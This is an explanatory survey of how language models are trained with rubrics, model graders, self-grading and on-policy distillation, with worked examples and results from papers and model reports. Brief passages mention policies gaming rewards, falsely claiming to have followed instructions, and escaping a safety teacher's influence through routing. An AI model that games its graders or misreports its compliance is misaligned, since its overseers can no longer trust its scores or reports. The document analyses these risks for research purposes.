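A rubric is a list of criteria, written by a person or a model, that a grader uses to score answers. Each criterion usually has a weight. Constitutional AI also had a model apply written principles, but a principle such as choosing the less harmful response leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. A rubric criterion can specify exactly what to check, such as whether a median function returns 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4.

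Applying the criteria takes much more work than writing them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) used about 20,000 medical prompts, each with a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, and the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Checking each criterion separately for every answer takes 112 to 320 verdicts per prompt, or at least 2.2 million for one pass through the data. Experts could perhaps write 20,000 rubrics, at great expense, but they could not give millions of verdicts during training.

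### Rule-based rewards at OpenAI

OpenAI developed its early version of the method in response to a problem with human labels. Some annotators ranking answers to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wrote the desired behaviour down as rules instead of relabelling the data, and had a model check whether answers followed the rules.

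They split the company's policy into propositions that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". Rules then ranked the combinations. For a request that the model should refuse outright, the ideal answer apologises briefly and says that it can't help, without criticising the user. The grader read the conversation and one proposition at a time, and the software recorded the probability it gave to "yes". The reward for an answer was

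$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{RM}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i,$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each $\phi_i$ is either the grader's probability for one proposition or a number calculated from several of them, and $w_i$ is its weight. The researchers fitted the weights to synthetic answers whose ranking they already knew, because they had told a model which faults to include in each.

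People labelled only 518 answers for this system, and the researchers used them to tune the grader's prompts. On those answers, the smallest grader judged the propositions correctly 44% of the time and the largest 94%. Accuracy may be lower on answers not used for tuning, but the range shows how much accuracy under the same written criteria depends on the model that applies them.

The trained policy scored 97.1 on a measure that combines refusing unsafe requests with answering safe ones. A policy trained on human safety labels scored 91.7, mainly because it refused too many harmless requests. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, reports that the company had used the method since GPT-4's launch. It also warns that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight, and that the rules are harder to apply to subjective work such as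 essays.

OpenAI reused one small set of propositions for many requests. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI worked on medicine and science, where each question needs its own criteria. Models such as GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each prompt using a reference answer, and labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers also tried one list of generic criteria, such as being concise, for every prompt, but it worked less well because it missed what particular questions required.

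### Turning verdicts into a score

The usual score is a weighted sum over the criteria, divided by the total of the positive weights:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Some rubrics also have negative weights for faults. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, uses criteria written by physicians and worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, quote one worth 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. Another takes off 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

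A rubric for the median function might have three criteria. Suppose the policy writes a correct, readable function whose description doesn't mention empty lists.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the correct median for lists of odd and even length | 5 | Met |
| Describes what the function returns, including for an empty list | 3 | Half met |
| Uses readable variable names | 2 | Met |

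With partial credit the score is (5 + 1.5 + 2) / 10, or 0.85. Without it, the second criterion earns nothing and the score is 0.70.

The same rubric, with partial credit, gives 0.35 to the tidy function with the bug and 0.50 to the terse one that works. If the description had a weight of 5 and correctness 3, the buggy function would win, 0.45 to 0.30. Choosing the weights is therefore a judgement about quality, as giving a verdict is.

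A grader can also read the whole rubric and give one overall score, without combining separate scores for each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way. However, a single score doesn't show which criterion lowered it.

### The trouble with partial credit

*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a model from the Chinese company StepFun that searches the web and writes long research reports. Graders initially rated each criterion as fully, partially or not satisfied, worth 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The developers found that strong models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, about what was "partially satisfied". They worried that this would make the reward unstable, so they dropped partial credit. Graders now treat a partly met requirement as unmet and a partly committed fault as fully committed.

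In the median example, suppose one grader considers the description half adequate and another inadequate. Partial credit gives scores of 0.85 and 0.70, while the strict rule gives 0.70 both times. But if the second grader considers the description fully adequate, the strict rule widens the gap from 0.15 to 0.30. The strict rule therefore makes the reward steadier only if graders disagree more about whether work is partly adequate or inadequate than about whether it is partly or fully adequate. It also gives the policy no reward for improving from inadequate to half adequate. The rubric's author could avoid both problems by splitting the criterion into one about the description and another about empty lists, each worth 1.5.

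Yes-or-no verdicts also create ties. A working function that meets only the first criterion scores 0.50, and so does a buggy function that meets the other two. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces each verdict with the grader's probability that the criterion is met minus its probability that it isn't. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the criterion counts as 0.8 instead of 1.

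They tested this on pairs of answers that had tied on yes-or-no verdicts. On the InfoBench benchmark, the probabilities identified the better answer in 98 of 140 ties, compared with 63 for random numbers. On IFBench, they did so in 68 of 115 ties, compared with 67 for random numbers. A grader's confidence is therefore useful for comparing some kinds of answer but, on this evidence, not all.

### Who should write the criteria

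Three studies compare rubric writers, each with its own measure, so the percentages below are comparable only within a column. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a grader chose the correct answer from each of the 1,147 pairs in RubricBench, which were chosen to be difficult. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did the same for research reports that experts had compared.

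| Who wrote the criteria | Gunjal and colleagues: trained policy's score | Sun and colleagues: correct choices | Lv and colleagues: correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the grader gave an overall score or choice | 23.9% | 55.2% | 60.3% |
| A model that saw only the prompt | 32.0% | 59.0% | 60.8% |
| A model guided by reference answers | 35.9% | – | – |
| A model guided by human preferences | – | 82.8% | 65.7% |
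| People, for each prompt | 34.8% | 83.1% | – |
| People, as one general list | – | – | 48.8% |

Rubrics that a model writes from the prompt alone add little in the second and third columns. Sun and colleagues argue that such rubrics describe general qualities of good answers, such as clarity and completeness, which both answers in a close pair have. When they repeated the test with five graders, the average was 57.3% with self-written rubrics and 57.4% without a rubric.

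The first column shows a larger gain, probably because Gunjal and colleagues used a small grader, GPT-4o mini, and rubrics from stronger models could supply knowledge it lacked. GPT-4o mini also graded the final test, so part of the gain may come from learning what that grader rewards. But policies trained on science rubrics also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test whose scores hardly depend on a grader's judgment.

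Rubrics written by people were not always good. The general list written by people did no better than chance on the pairs of research reports, which had few obvious faults because they had already passed a quality check. Criteria have to fit the prompt, whether people or models write them. When given reference answers, models wrote rubrics that trained a policy about as well as the physicians' rubrics did.

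### Learning criteria from human preferences

Sun and colleagues started from 36,591 human-labelled preference pairs in HelpSteer3. They asked a model what distinguished the two answers in each pair, rather than the usual question of what makes an answer good. For the median functions, the usual question might produce "the code is clear", while theirs should produce a criterion about even-length lists. They ended up with a bank of about 1,000 criteria. A small network selects six of them for each new prompt, and each criterion has a learned weight.

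The researchers then looked for pairs that the bank still ranked wrongly, or ranked correctly by only a narrow margin. For each pair, a model wrote a plausible but worse alternative to the preferred answer, and the researchers used these cases to find more criteria. Using the usual question instead lowered accuracy on RubricBench from 82.8% to 73.5%. Giving the selected criteria equal weights lowered it to 64.3%, so the weights affected accuracy more than the choice of question did.

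The learned rubrics nearly matched human ones overall, but the two disagreed on 27% of pairs, and each was right in about half of those. When one user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, the learned rubric favoured a neat list of suggestions, while the human rubric required the revised text. Human rubrics did better on safety, at 92.5% against 83.8%. On the safety part of another benchmark, the learned rubrics lowered the grader's accuracy from 83.3% to 72.4%. Sun and colleagues did not train a policy with their rubrics, so it is unknown whether the high accuracy would carry over to training.

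Lv and colleagues trained a model to write a new rubric for each request. Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of reports, with three experts for each pair. In training, the model received a reward of 1 if its rubric scored the experts' preferred report higher and −1 if it didn't. It also received a smaller reward when another model judged the rubric coherent and complete. The model's accuracy rose from 58.5% to 65.7%.

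The researchers describe 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agreed, as a practical upper limit. That is probably too low, so the rubric writer still has room to improve. The test compares rubrics with the majority of three experts, which is more reliable than any one of them. If the experts were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, a fourth expert would match the majority about 78% of the time.

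The rubric writer was still useful for training. A research model trained with its rubrics scored 49.3 on a benchmark of research reports, compared with 43.4 for one trained with GPT-5's rubrics and 42.9 for one trained with the general list. Models graded that benchmark, so experts might not see the same improvement. However, the experts' comparisons were needed only once, and the rubric writer can keep producing criteria for new requests.

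RUBRIC-ARROW alternates between training the grader and training the rubric writer. In one phase, the rubric writer is fixed and the grader is rewarded for scoring preferred answers above rejected ones. In the next, the grader is fixed and the writer is rewarded for rubrics that lead to the right ranking, with a penalty for long or repetitive ones. After a warm-up with labels from GPT-5 mini, the alternating training needs only preference pairs.

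Jiang and colleagues report that RUBRIC-ARROW averages 73.1 across ten benchmark scores, against 70.1 for what they call the strongest rubric-based rival. But their results include another rubric-based system at 71.7, so the lead is closer to 1.4 points. When RUBRIC-ARROW supplied the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model's average score rose from 56.1 to 65.4. It rose to 63.0 with a conventional reward model. One weakness of the design is that its rewards depend only on the final ranking, so the grader need not apply a criterion as a person would read it. The written criteria may therefore explain the score less well than they appear to.

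### Faults that no criterion covers

A rubric can also fail because of what it omits. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to analyse the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. A rubric written from one general point of view rewarded listing all the companies and describing each one. An answer could score well by briefly describing a few familiar companies, such as Apple and Amazon. The rubric had no criterion for whether the task was feasible in a single answer.

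Fu and colleagues had a model write criteria from five points of view, including those of a user, an expert and a teacher, and then combined the lists. One combined rubric rewarded an answer for admitting that full coverage was impractical and proposing a narrower scope. Across three benchmarks, the combined rubrics scored 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points higher than the best alternative tested, without using any preference data. But because the same model wrote all five lists, they could still all omit the same criterion.

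*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) looks for such gaps in medical rubrics by inserting errors into answers and grading both versions. If the grader changes none of its verdicts, the answer with the error gets the same score as the original. A physician reading that answer might notice the error at once, but the physician who wrote the rubric never saw that answer.

### How far graders agree with physicians

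HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its grader and compares the model's verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the same criteria. It measures agreement with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that a grader can't score well by marking every criterion met. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another.

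*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, also tested graders on 52 of the English cases, where they scored lower (0.667 to 0.674) than physicians did against one another (0.728). *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that its own grader scored higher, at 0.844 and 0.808 against two groups of physicians, on 82,500 verdicts. Graders seem to agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, but not reliably better.

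Two physicians in the Japanese project still disagreed on 24.4% of 911 criteria. At that rate, they would differ on about three criteria in a rubric of twelve.

### When the grader changes and the rubric doesn't

Small differences between graders can add up during training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model under five graders, using the same rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues. The model scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterward, depending on the grader. On GPQA Diamond, the trained models scored between 0.345 and 0.406.

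Averaging two graders did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 together produced a policy that scored 0.307, below the 0.338 from DeepSeek alone. The researchers did better by taking account of each grader's confidence. They read the probabilities that a grader gave to the ratings 1 to 5, calculated the average rating and the variance, and set

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{variance}}.$$

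Suppose one grader puts all its probability on a rating of 4, while another splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The first has an average of 4 and a confidence of 1. The second has an average of 3, a variance of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. The combined rating is (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5, or 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

If two graders' scores for an answer differed by more than a set limit, the researchers removed that answer's influence on training. On the medical task, the limit was 1.2 points on a five-point scale. Weighting the DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini grades by confidence gave a score of 0.330, and also applying the limit raised it to 0.364. A grader from another model family also ranked the model trained with both methods first, although the improvement on science questions was not statistically significant.

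The exact medical figures need caution. In a test on 1,000 prompts, the score was 0.314 with every answer kept, 0.273 with 2% of answers dropped, and 0.330 with 5% dropped. Removing a few disputed answers is unlikely to lower the score and then raise it by that much, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of this pattern and part of the spread between graders. The science scores are each averaged over five runs, so they are better evidence that the choice of grader matters.

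Dropping disagreements can also discard correct judgments. Liu, Harrington and colleagues point out that one grader may have noticed a safety problem that the other missed. The policy then learns nothing from that answer. Filters on human labels can similarly delete a minority view that was right.

### Whether expert criteria make the reward human feedback

If a cardiologist writes every criterion for a set of questions about heart disease and a model judges every answer against those criteria, it is unclear whether the resulting reward counts as human feedback.

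The best argument that it does is that the cardiologist has already decided so much. A specific criterion with a fixed weight settles what a good answer contains and how much that matters, which may leave the grader little to do beyond checking whether the answer meets the criterion. A rubric may also convey the expert's views more faithfully than ordinary RLHF, where a reward model has to infer people's reasons from their choices. If a grader agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with one another, replacing it with a second cardiologist might change about as many verdicts as swapping one cardiologist for another.

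But feedback is a response to something, and the cardiologist has read none of the policy's answers, so can't object to a dangerous sentence that no criterion anticipated. InstructGPT's contractors had read the answers they judged. The grader's judgement also affects the reward. OpenAI's graders ranged from 44% to 94% accuracy on the same propositions. Mu and colleagues wrote rules as detailed as an annotator's instructions and still called their method AI feedback.

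The second argument is stronger, because the reward depends on verdicts that no person gave. "Human criteria with AI verdicts" is a more accurate description than "human feedback". The human share of the judgment depends on how the criteria are worded. A grader has almost no discretion over whether a refusal contains an apology, but a lot over whether an answer expresses suitable uncertainty. The cardiologist could increase the human share by reading a sample of graded answers, correcting the verdicts and adding criteria for faults that the rubric missed, so that a person was responding to what the policy had written.

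## Models that grade during reinforcement learning

A grader model scores each new answer while the policy is training, and the score becomes the reward. Other AI feedback can be stored for months before anyone trains on it.

Stored labels go out of date as the policy changes, whereas a live grader judges what the policy writes now. But people can't check the live grader's verdicts before the policy learns from them. An expert can read a sample of stored labels and correct the labelling instructions before training begins, but can only test a live grader beforehand on other answers or read a sample of its grades afterwards.

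*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for a model that writes research reports. Each time the policy writes a report, a language model scores it from 0 to 4 on every criterion in a rubric. Software turns these scores into a weighted average between 0 and 1 and combines it with three other rewards:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}.$$

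Suppose a poor report earns full marks for its format, citations and searches. If the grader gives it 0.9 on the rubric when it deserves 0.1, the total reward rises from 0.55 to 0.95. The other rewards make up half the total, so they halve the effect of the grader's mistake, but they don't help anyone detect it.

### Scalar, generative and self-grading models

A scalar reward model, such as the one behind InstructGPT, outputs a number without explanation. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek unveils new technique for smarter, scalable AI reward models* notes that such a model gives the same number every time it scores the same answer, so running it again adds no information.

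A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score. When grading the tidy median function, it might work through an even-length list, identify the wrong result, and give the function 2 out of 10. Its prompt can also include a rubric or a reference answer, so a developer can change the criteria without training a new model. Writing a paragraph or more for every answer makes scoring slower.

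Generative models choose their words partly at random, so repeated runs can produce different scores. *DeepSeek-GRM*, a generative reward model from DeepSeek, adds up the scores from several runs. Suppose three runs give the buggy function 8, 4 and 4, and the working function 7, 8 and 7. The first run missed the bug and would pick the wrong function by itself, but the working function wins on total score, 22 to 16. Adding scores doesn't help when every run misses the same bug. DeepSeek also trained a second, scalar model to guide how the scores are combined.

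DeepSeek-GRM was itself trained with reinforcement learning. When it scored several answers, it received a reward of 1 if it gave the highest score to the answer known to be best, and −1 otherwise. When it scored a single answer, its score had to match the known score to earn a reward of 1. As with RUBRIC-ARROW's grader, the reward depended only on the result, so DeepSeek-GRM could give a wrong explanation and still receive the full reward if its result happened to be right.

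In self-grading, the policy scores its own answers. It writes them in response to one prompt, then judges them in response to a second. A self-grading model is usually also a generative reward model. Each update to the policy can change how it grades, whereas a separate grader changes only if the developer retrains it.

A grader can score answers individually or compare them in pairs. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 verdicts, while scoring them individually takes eight. VentureBeat also notes that models built to compare pairs can't easily rate a single answer.

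### How grades change the policy

A score of 0.7 means little on its own, since it might be poor for an easy request and excellent for a hard one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek R1, has the policy answer each prompt several times and compares the answers with one another. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

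Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable. The table shows four answers to one prompt, first with accurate grades and then with the worst answer mistakenly graded 0.9 instead of 0.1.

| Answer | Accurate grade | Advantage | Grade with one mistake | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Decent | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.7 | −1.00 |
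| Decent | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.7 | −1.00 |
| Worst | 0.1 | −1.67 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

The mistake raises the average from 0.6 to 0.8, so the two decent answers fall below it. Training then rewards the worst answer as much as the best and pushes the policy away from the decent ones, even though the grader scored those correctly.

The damage depends on how often the grader makes this mistake. If it does so at random in a share $p$ of such groups, a decent answer's average advantage is $0.33(1-p) - p$, which becomes negative once $p$ exceeds 25%, while the worst answer's stays negative until $p$ reaches 62.5%. Occasional random mistakes therefore mostly slow training, but a grader that misses the even-length bug every time will steadily train the policy to write it.

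A grader that scores every answer 0.2 too high does no harm, because subtracting the average score removes the excess. If all four answers contain the same bug and the grader misses it each time, they get equal scores and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. Grades of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 produce advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, a wider gap between best and worst than the accurate grades in the table produced. If the grader can't reliably tell such answers apart, the division scales its noise up to the size of a real difference in quality.

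Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, leaves out the division. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes subtracting the group's average reward and using the difference directly. With the mistake in the table, each decent answer would then get −0.1 instead of −1, and the four nearly identical answers would get between −0.01 and 0.01. The drawback is that small but real differences also count for less.

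### What open-weight developers grade

Developers who release a model's weights often publish a report on its training. These reports describe which answers a program grades, which a model grades, and sometimes what people contribute. They describe less consistently how developers update the grader as the policy changes. A grader trained on the policy's earlier answers may misjudge a style the policy has adopted since.

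Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* describes the reinforcement learning of a 2025 model on both verifiable and open-ended tasks. Programs graded mathematics, logic and code. For complicated instructions, a program checked requirements such as length, a model judged the less mechanical ones, and a further check looked for false claims of having followed an instruction. Moonshot also trained a separate judge to find factual claims unsupported by the material K2 was given.

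For creative writing and other open-ended requests, K2 graded its own answers, comparing them in pairs using three sets of rubrics. One set expressed the values Moonshot wanted in an assistant, another targeted known ways of gaming the reward, and people on Moonshot's data team wrote the third for particular kinds of request. Moonshot could make some criteria mandatory, but K2 could weigh the rest against its own learned preferences.

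Moonshot first trained K2 to grade during supervised fine-tuning, using public and in-house preference data. It then kept updating the grader throughout reinforcement learning, using K2's latest answers to verifiable tasks, where a program had already determined which answers were correct.

Moonshot used model graders more widely in training Kimi K2.5, applying generative reward models to chat, coding, web search, and creating documents and other artefacts. These models scored qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and appearance, while programs checked whether the work succeeded. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task to make the reward harder to game. Kimi K2, the previous generation, checked the answers to some synthetic visual puzzles.

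During K2.5's training, programs also graded answers on length, not just correctness. In alternating phases, if the model was already solving a problem often enough, a correct answer received no reward if it exceeded a set length. When Moonshot tested this method on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, outputs became 25–30% shorter with little effect on performance.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger change from R1, whose final stage used reward models for general requests. For V4, DeepSeek kept rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, but stopped using scalar reward models because they need a lot of human annotation. Instead, the policy grades hard-to-verify answers against rubrics. DeepSeek also trains this grading with reinforcement learning, so the same model learns both to write and to judge.

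DeepSeek says this worked with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The number of annotations is hard to estimate. NVIDIA's model card for the larger of the two V4 models, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, lists the training labelling as "Undisclosed".

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) shows that grading even "verifiable" tasks may involve a model's judgement. For mathematics, code and logic, programs and a language model together compared answers with known solutions. Xiaomi doesn't explain what each did, but a model could, for example, recognise that "one half" and 0.5 are the same answer. A stronger language model graded helpfulness and safety using detailed rubrics and reference answers.

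MiMo edited files and ran commands on more than 100,000 coding tasks, and unit tests determined the reward. For web development, software opened each page MiMo had built and recorded a video. A vision model then scored the video on the page's appearance, whether the page worked and whether the code ran. Xiaomi found that judging video led to fewer hallucinations than judging a still image.

| Model | Graded by programs | Graded by models | What people supplied | How the grader keeps up |
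|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Mathematics, logic, code, simple constraints | Open-ended answers (by K2 itself), subtle instructions, unsupported claims | Some reference answers, rubrics and safety prompts | Updated on K2's latest answers to verifiable tasks |
| Kimi K2.5 | Verifiable reasoning, agent tasks, most visual tasks | Helpfulness, detail, appearance, some puzzles | Annotation for the fine-tuning data | Not explained in the account of its rewards |
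| DeepSeek-V4 | Tasks with rules or test cases | Hard-to-verify tasks (by the policy itself) | A small set of annotations | Trained jointly with the policy |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Unit tests; part of the checking in mathematics and logic | Helpfulness, safety, web pages, the rest of the checking | Real web pages and software issues as source material | No updating described |

None of these accounts describes a person grading answers while the policy trains. People's judgements enter earlier, through reference answers, rubrics and annotations.

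### Whether self-grading is circular

Critics of self-grading can object that a policy's own grades can't teach it what it doesn't already know. For example, a policy that doesn't account for even-length lists will write a median function that gets them wrong, then give that function a high score, such as 0.9, when it grades. The update makes the faulty function more probable, and nothing in the training loop supplies the correct median.

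A model's bias towards its own output matters less during reinforcement learning than when a judge compares different models. All the answers in a group come from the same policy, so a fixed bonus for that policy's work cancels out. The bias would still affect training if the grader gave higher scores to the answers most typical of the policy. Training would then make the policy's answers more alike without making them better.

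Self-grading can still add information, because judging is a different task from writing. The grader has a finished function to test and a rubric that lists what to look for, and it can work through examples. A policy that quickly writes the buggy function might find the bug when asked to trace the code on four numbers. But self-grading only brings out knowledge the model already has, and the model's beliefs may be wrong.

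Moonshot trains the grader on tasks where a program can check the answer. For example, K2 might write several median functions, and unit tests would show which ones work. Training the grader on those results teaches it to notice untested cases. Moonshot hopes that a grader that has learned to check code carefully will also read a historical essay more carefully. Because the examples come from the current policy, the grader keeps learning about the policy's current mistakes.

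This works well for mistakes of fact and reasoning, but much less well for matters of taste. A grader can learn from unit tests to look for missing cases, but not to recognize that a letter of condolence is too cheerful. K2 depends on its original preference data and rubrics for such judgments, and DeepSeek-V4 depends on its rubrics and small set of human annotations. Training on more mathematics problems won't fill gaps in those sources.

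Moonshot credits its procedure with better creative writing and a better grasp of what users want. These gains come from the whole training recipe, so they don't isolate the anchor's contribution. A direct test would be to train two policies from the same starting point, one with a grader updated on verifiable tasks and one with a frozen grader, and have people compare their essays and letters without knowing which policy wrote them.

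A separate grader keeps the policy from grading itself, but it may share the policy's blind spots if it learned from much the same text. If the grader never changes, the policy may eventually become the better judge. If developers update it, a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing from one week to the next. GRPO still works in that case because it compares only answers to the same prompt, but a rising average score is no longer evidence that the answers are improving.

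### On-policy distillation

Some recent models receive much of their final training through distillation, which doesn't require grades. Distillation trains one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. In its simplest form, the student learns to imitate answers that the teacher has written. But the student is then trained only on the teacher's text, while in use it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes.

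On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student writes the answer, and the teacher writes nothing. At each token, software reads the probability the teacher would have given to the token the student chose. The training signal is

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the student's token and $y_{<t}$ is everything the student has written before it. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the method as a one-line change to GRPO, in which this quantity replaces the group-relative advantage. A GRPO grade applies to a whole answer, but here an answer of 300 tokens gets 300 separate signals.

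Suppose the student is writing a median function and has just sorted the list. The student usually returns the middle entry straight away. The teacher would usually store the length in a variable `n` first, so it can check whether the length is odd or even. The table treats all other continuations as one token to keep the example small.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal |
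|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| `n` | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.95 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Training makes `return` less likely in this position if the student writes it, and `n` more likely if the student writes that instead. The average signal, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.91. It reaches its maximum of zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, whether or not the teacher's function works.

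The table also shows why the signal is noisy, since any single attempt gives −1.39, 1.95 or 0, and none of these is close to the average. DeepSeek found that learning from single sampled tokens often made training unstable, so for V4 it calculated the average over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. *Micius-Flash* (2026), on a more recent model, describes a compromise that needs less computation. It keeps the teacher's 32 most probable tokens and groups the rest together, as the table does. This method also weights the average by the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's, which pushes the student harder to learn things the teacher does often and the student rarely does.

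### Many teachers for one student

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the use of several teacher models to MiMo-V2-Flash. Training one model on mathematics, coding and agent tasks together can improve one skill at the expense of another. Separate teams can instead train a specialist model for each subject and then distil all the specialists into one student.

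DeepSeek reached this method in stages, according to Lambert and Timbers. It trained V3, released in December 2024, with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. A year later, for V3.2, it trained six specialists with reinforcement learning, had one model imitate their answers, and finished with GRPO on a mixture of tasks. For V4, in April 2026, it trained more than ten specialists and merged them through on-policy distillation. NVIDIA also used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June 2026, and repeated the process with refreshed teachers.

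Moonshot also adopted the method. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, agent and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. Diogenes's *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on that work, counts nine specialists, one for each combination of three subjects and three effort levels. arxiviq's *Kimi K3*, a newsletter summary, adds that Moonshot capped the teacher's signal to limit any single token's influence. These accounts of K3 and Nemotron explain how the specialists were merged, but not what graded them.

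Other developers have used smaller groups of teachers. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes merging five specialists in different kinds of coding and search work, and Micius-Flash had four teachers. But Lambert and Timbers found no mention of the method for Kimi K2.5, and Microsoft instead merged the specialists for MAI-Thinking-1 by training the model to imitate their written solutions.

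Xiaomi published a comparison of MiMo-V2-Flash, the student model, with its teachers. The student scored higher than the best available teacher on eight of 12 benchmark scores, usually by less than two points, and lower on the other four.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
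| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student kept most of the specialists' skill in mathematics and coding, but gained only about a third of the improvement available from the search teacher. Its creative writing got worse. Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance "across all domains" is therefore too strong.

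Pure imitation can't explain how a student beats its teacher. By default, Xiaomi added ordinary graded rewards to the teacher's signal:

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi_{\text{student}}} + \alpha A_{\text{graded}}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 1 and the student's function passes its tests, earning a graded advantage of 1, the signal for writing `return` rises from −1.39 to −0.39. Passing the tests therefore offsets most of the teacher's penalty. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* describes the same addition in the later MiMo-V2.5, where it lets the student improve beyond any one teacher. MiMo-V2.5 also used a frozen copy of the student as a teacher on prompts where the specialists would have pushed the student toward unfamiliar outputs.

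Designers who use several teachers must also decide which teacher handles which prompt. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists choices that the designers of every such system must make, including how relevant each teacher is, how much weight to give it and how to handle conflicts between teachers. Micius-Flash assigns each answer to a single teacher based on the type of task. If a system like that had separate coding and safety teachers, a request for malicious code might go to the coding teacher alone, and the safety teacher would not influence the answer.

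### Whether distillation is evaluation

On-policy distillation is hard to classify. A teacher model supplies a training signal for every token, which is more supervision than any grader gives, but it doesn't use a rubric or judge whether the function works. The signal of −1.39 means only that the teacher assigned `return` a lower probability than the student did.

The distillation signal has the same mathematical form as the drift penalty in ordinary RLHF, which supports treating it as something other than evaluation. In ordinary RLHF, the policy maximises a reward minus a weighted penalty for drifting from the model it started as. Removing the reward, setting the penalty's weight to 1 and replacing the starting model with the teacher gives the distillation signal. InstructGPT uses a drift penalty of this kind, and it is not usually described as a judgement of the model's answers.

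However, a model's probabilities can reflect earlier judgements. Direct preference optimisation uses a very similar ratio in place of a reward model's score, because training on preferences makes preferred answers more probable. Learning from graded answers changes a teacher in the same way. It may give `n` a high probability because its own functions failed unit tests whenever it skipped the check.

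"Model supervision without an explicit evaluation" is therefore a fair description of pure on-policy distillation. An expert auditing a grader can read 100 of its verdicts and count how many are wrong, but distillation produces no verdicts to check, because a probability for one token isn't a claim that anyone can mark right or wrong. The expert can only test the finished student or examine the grades that trained its teachers. A mathematics specialist's grades might all have come from a program, but those for MiMo's safety specialist came from a language model with a rubric. The student inherits that model's mistakes even though the model never grades it.

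## What models learn from being graded by models

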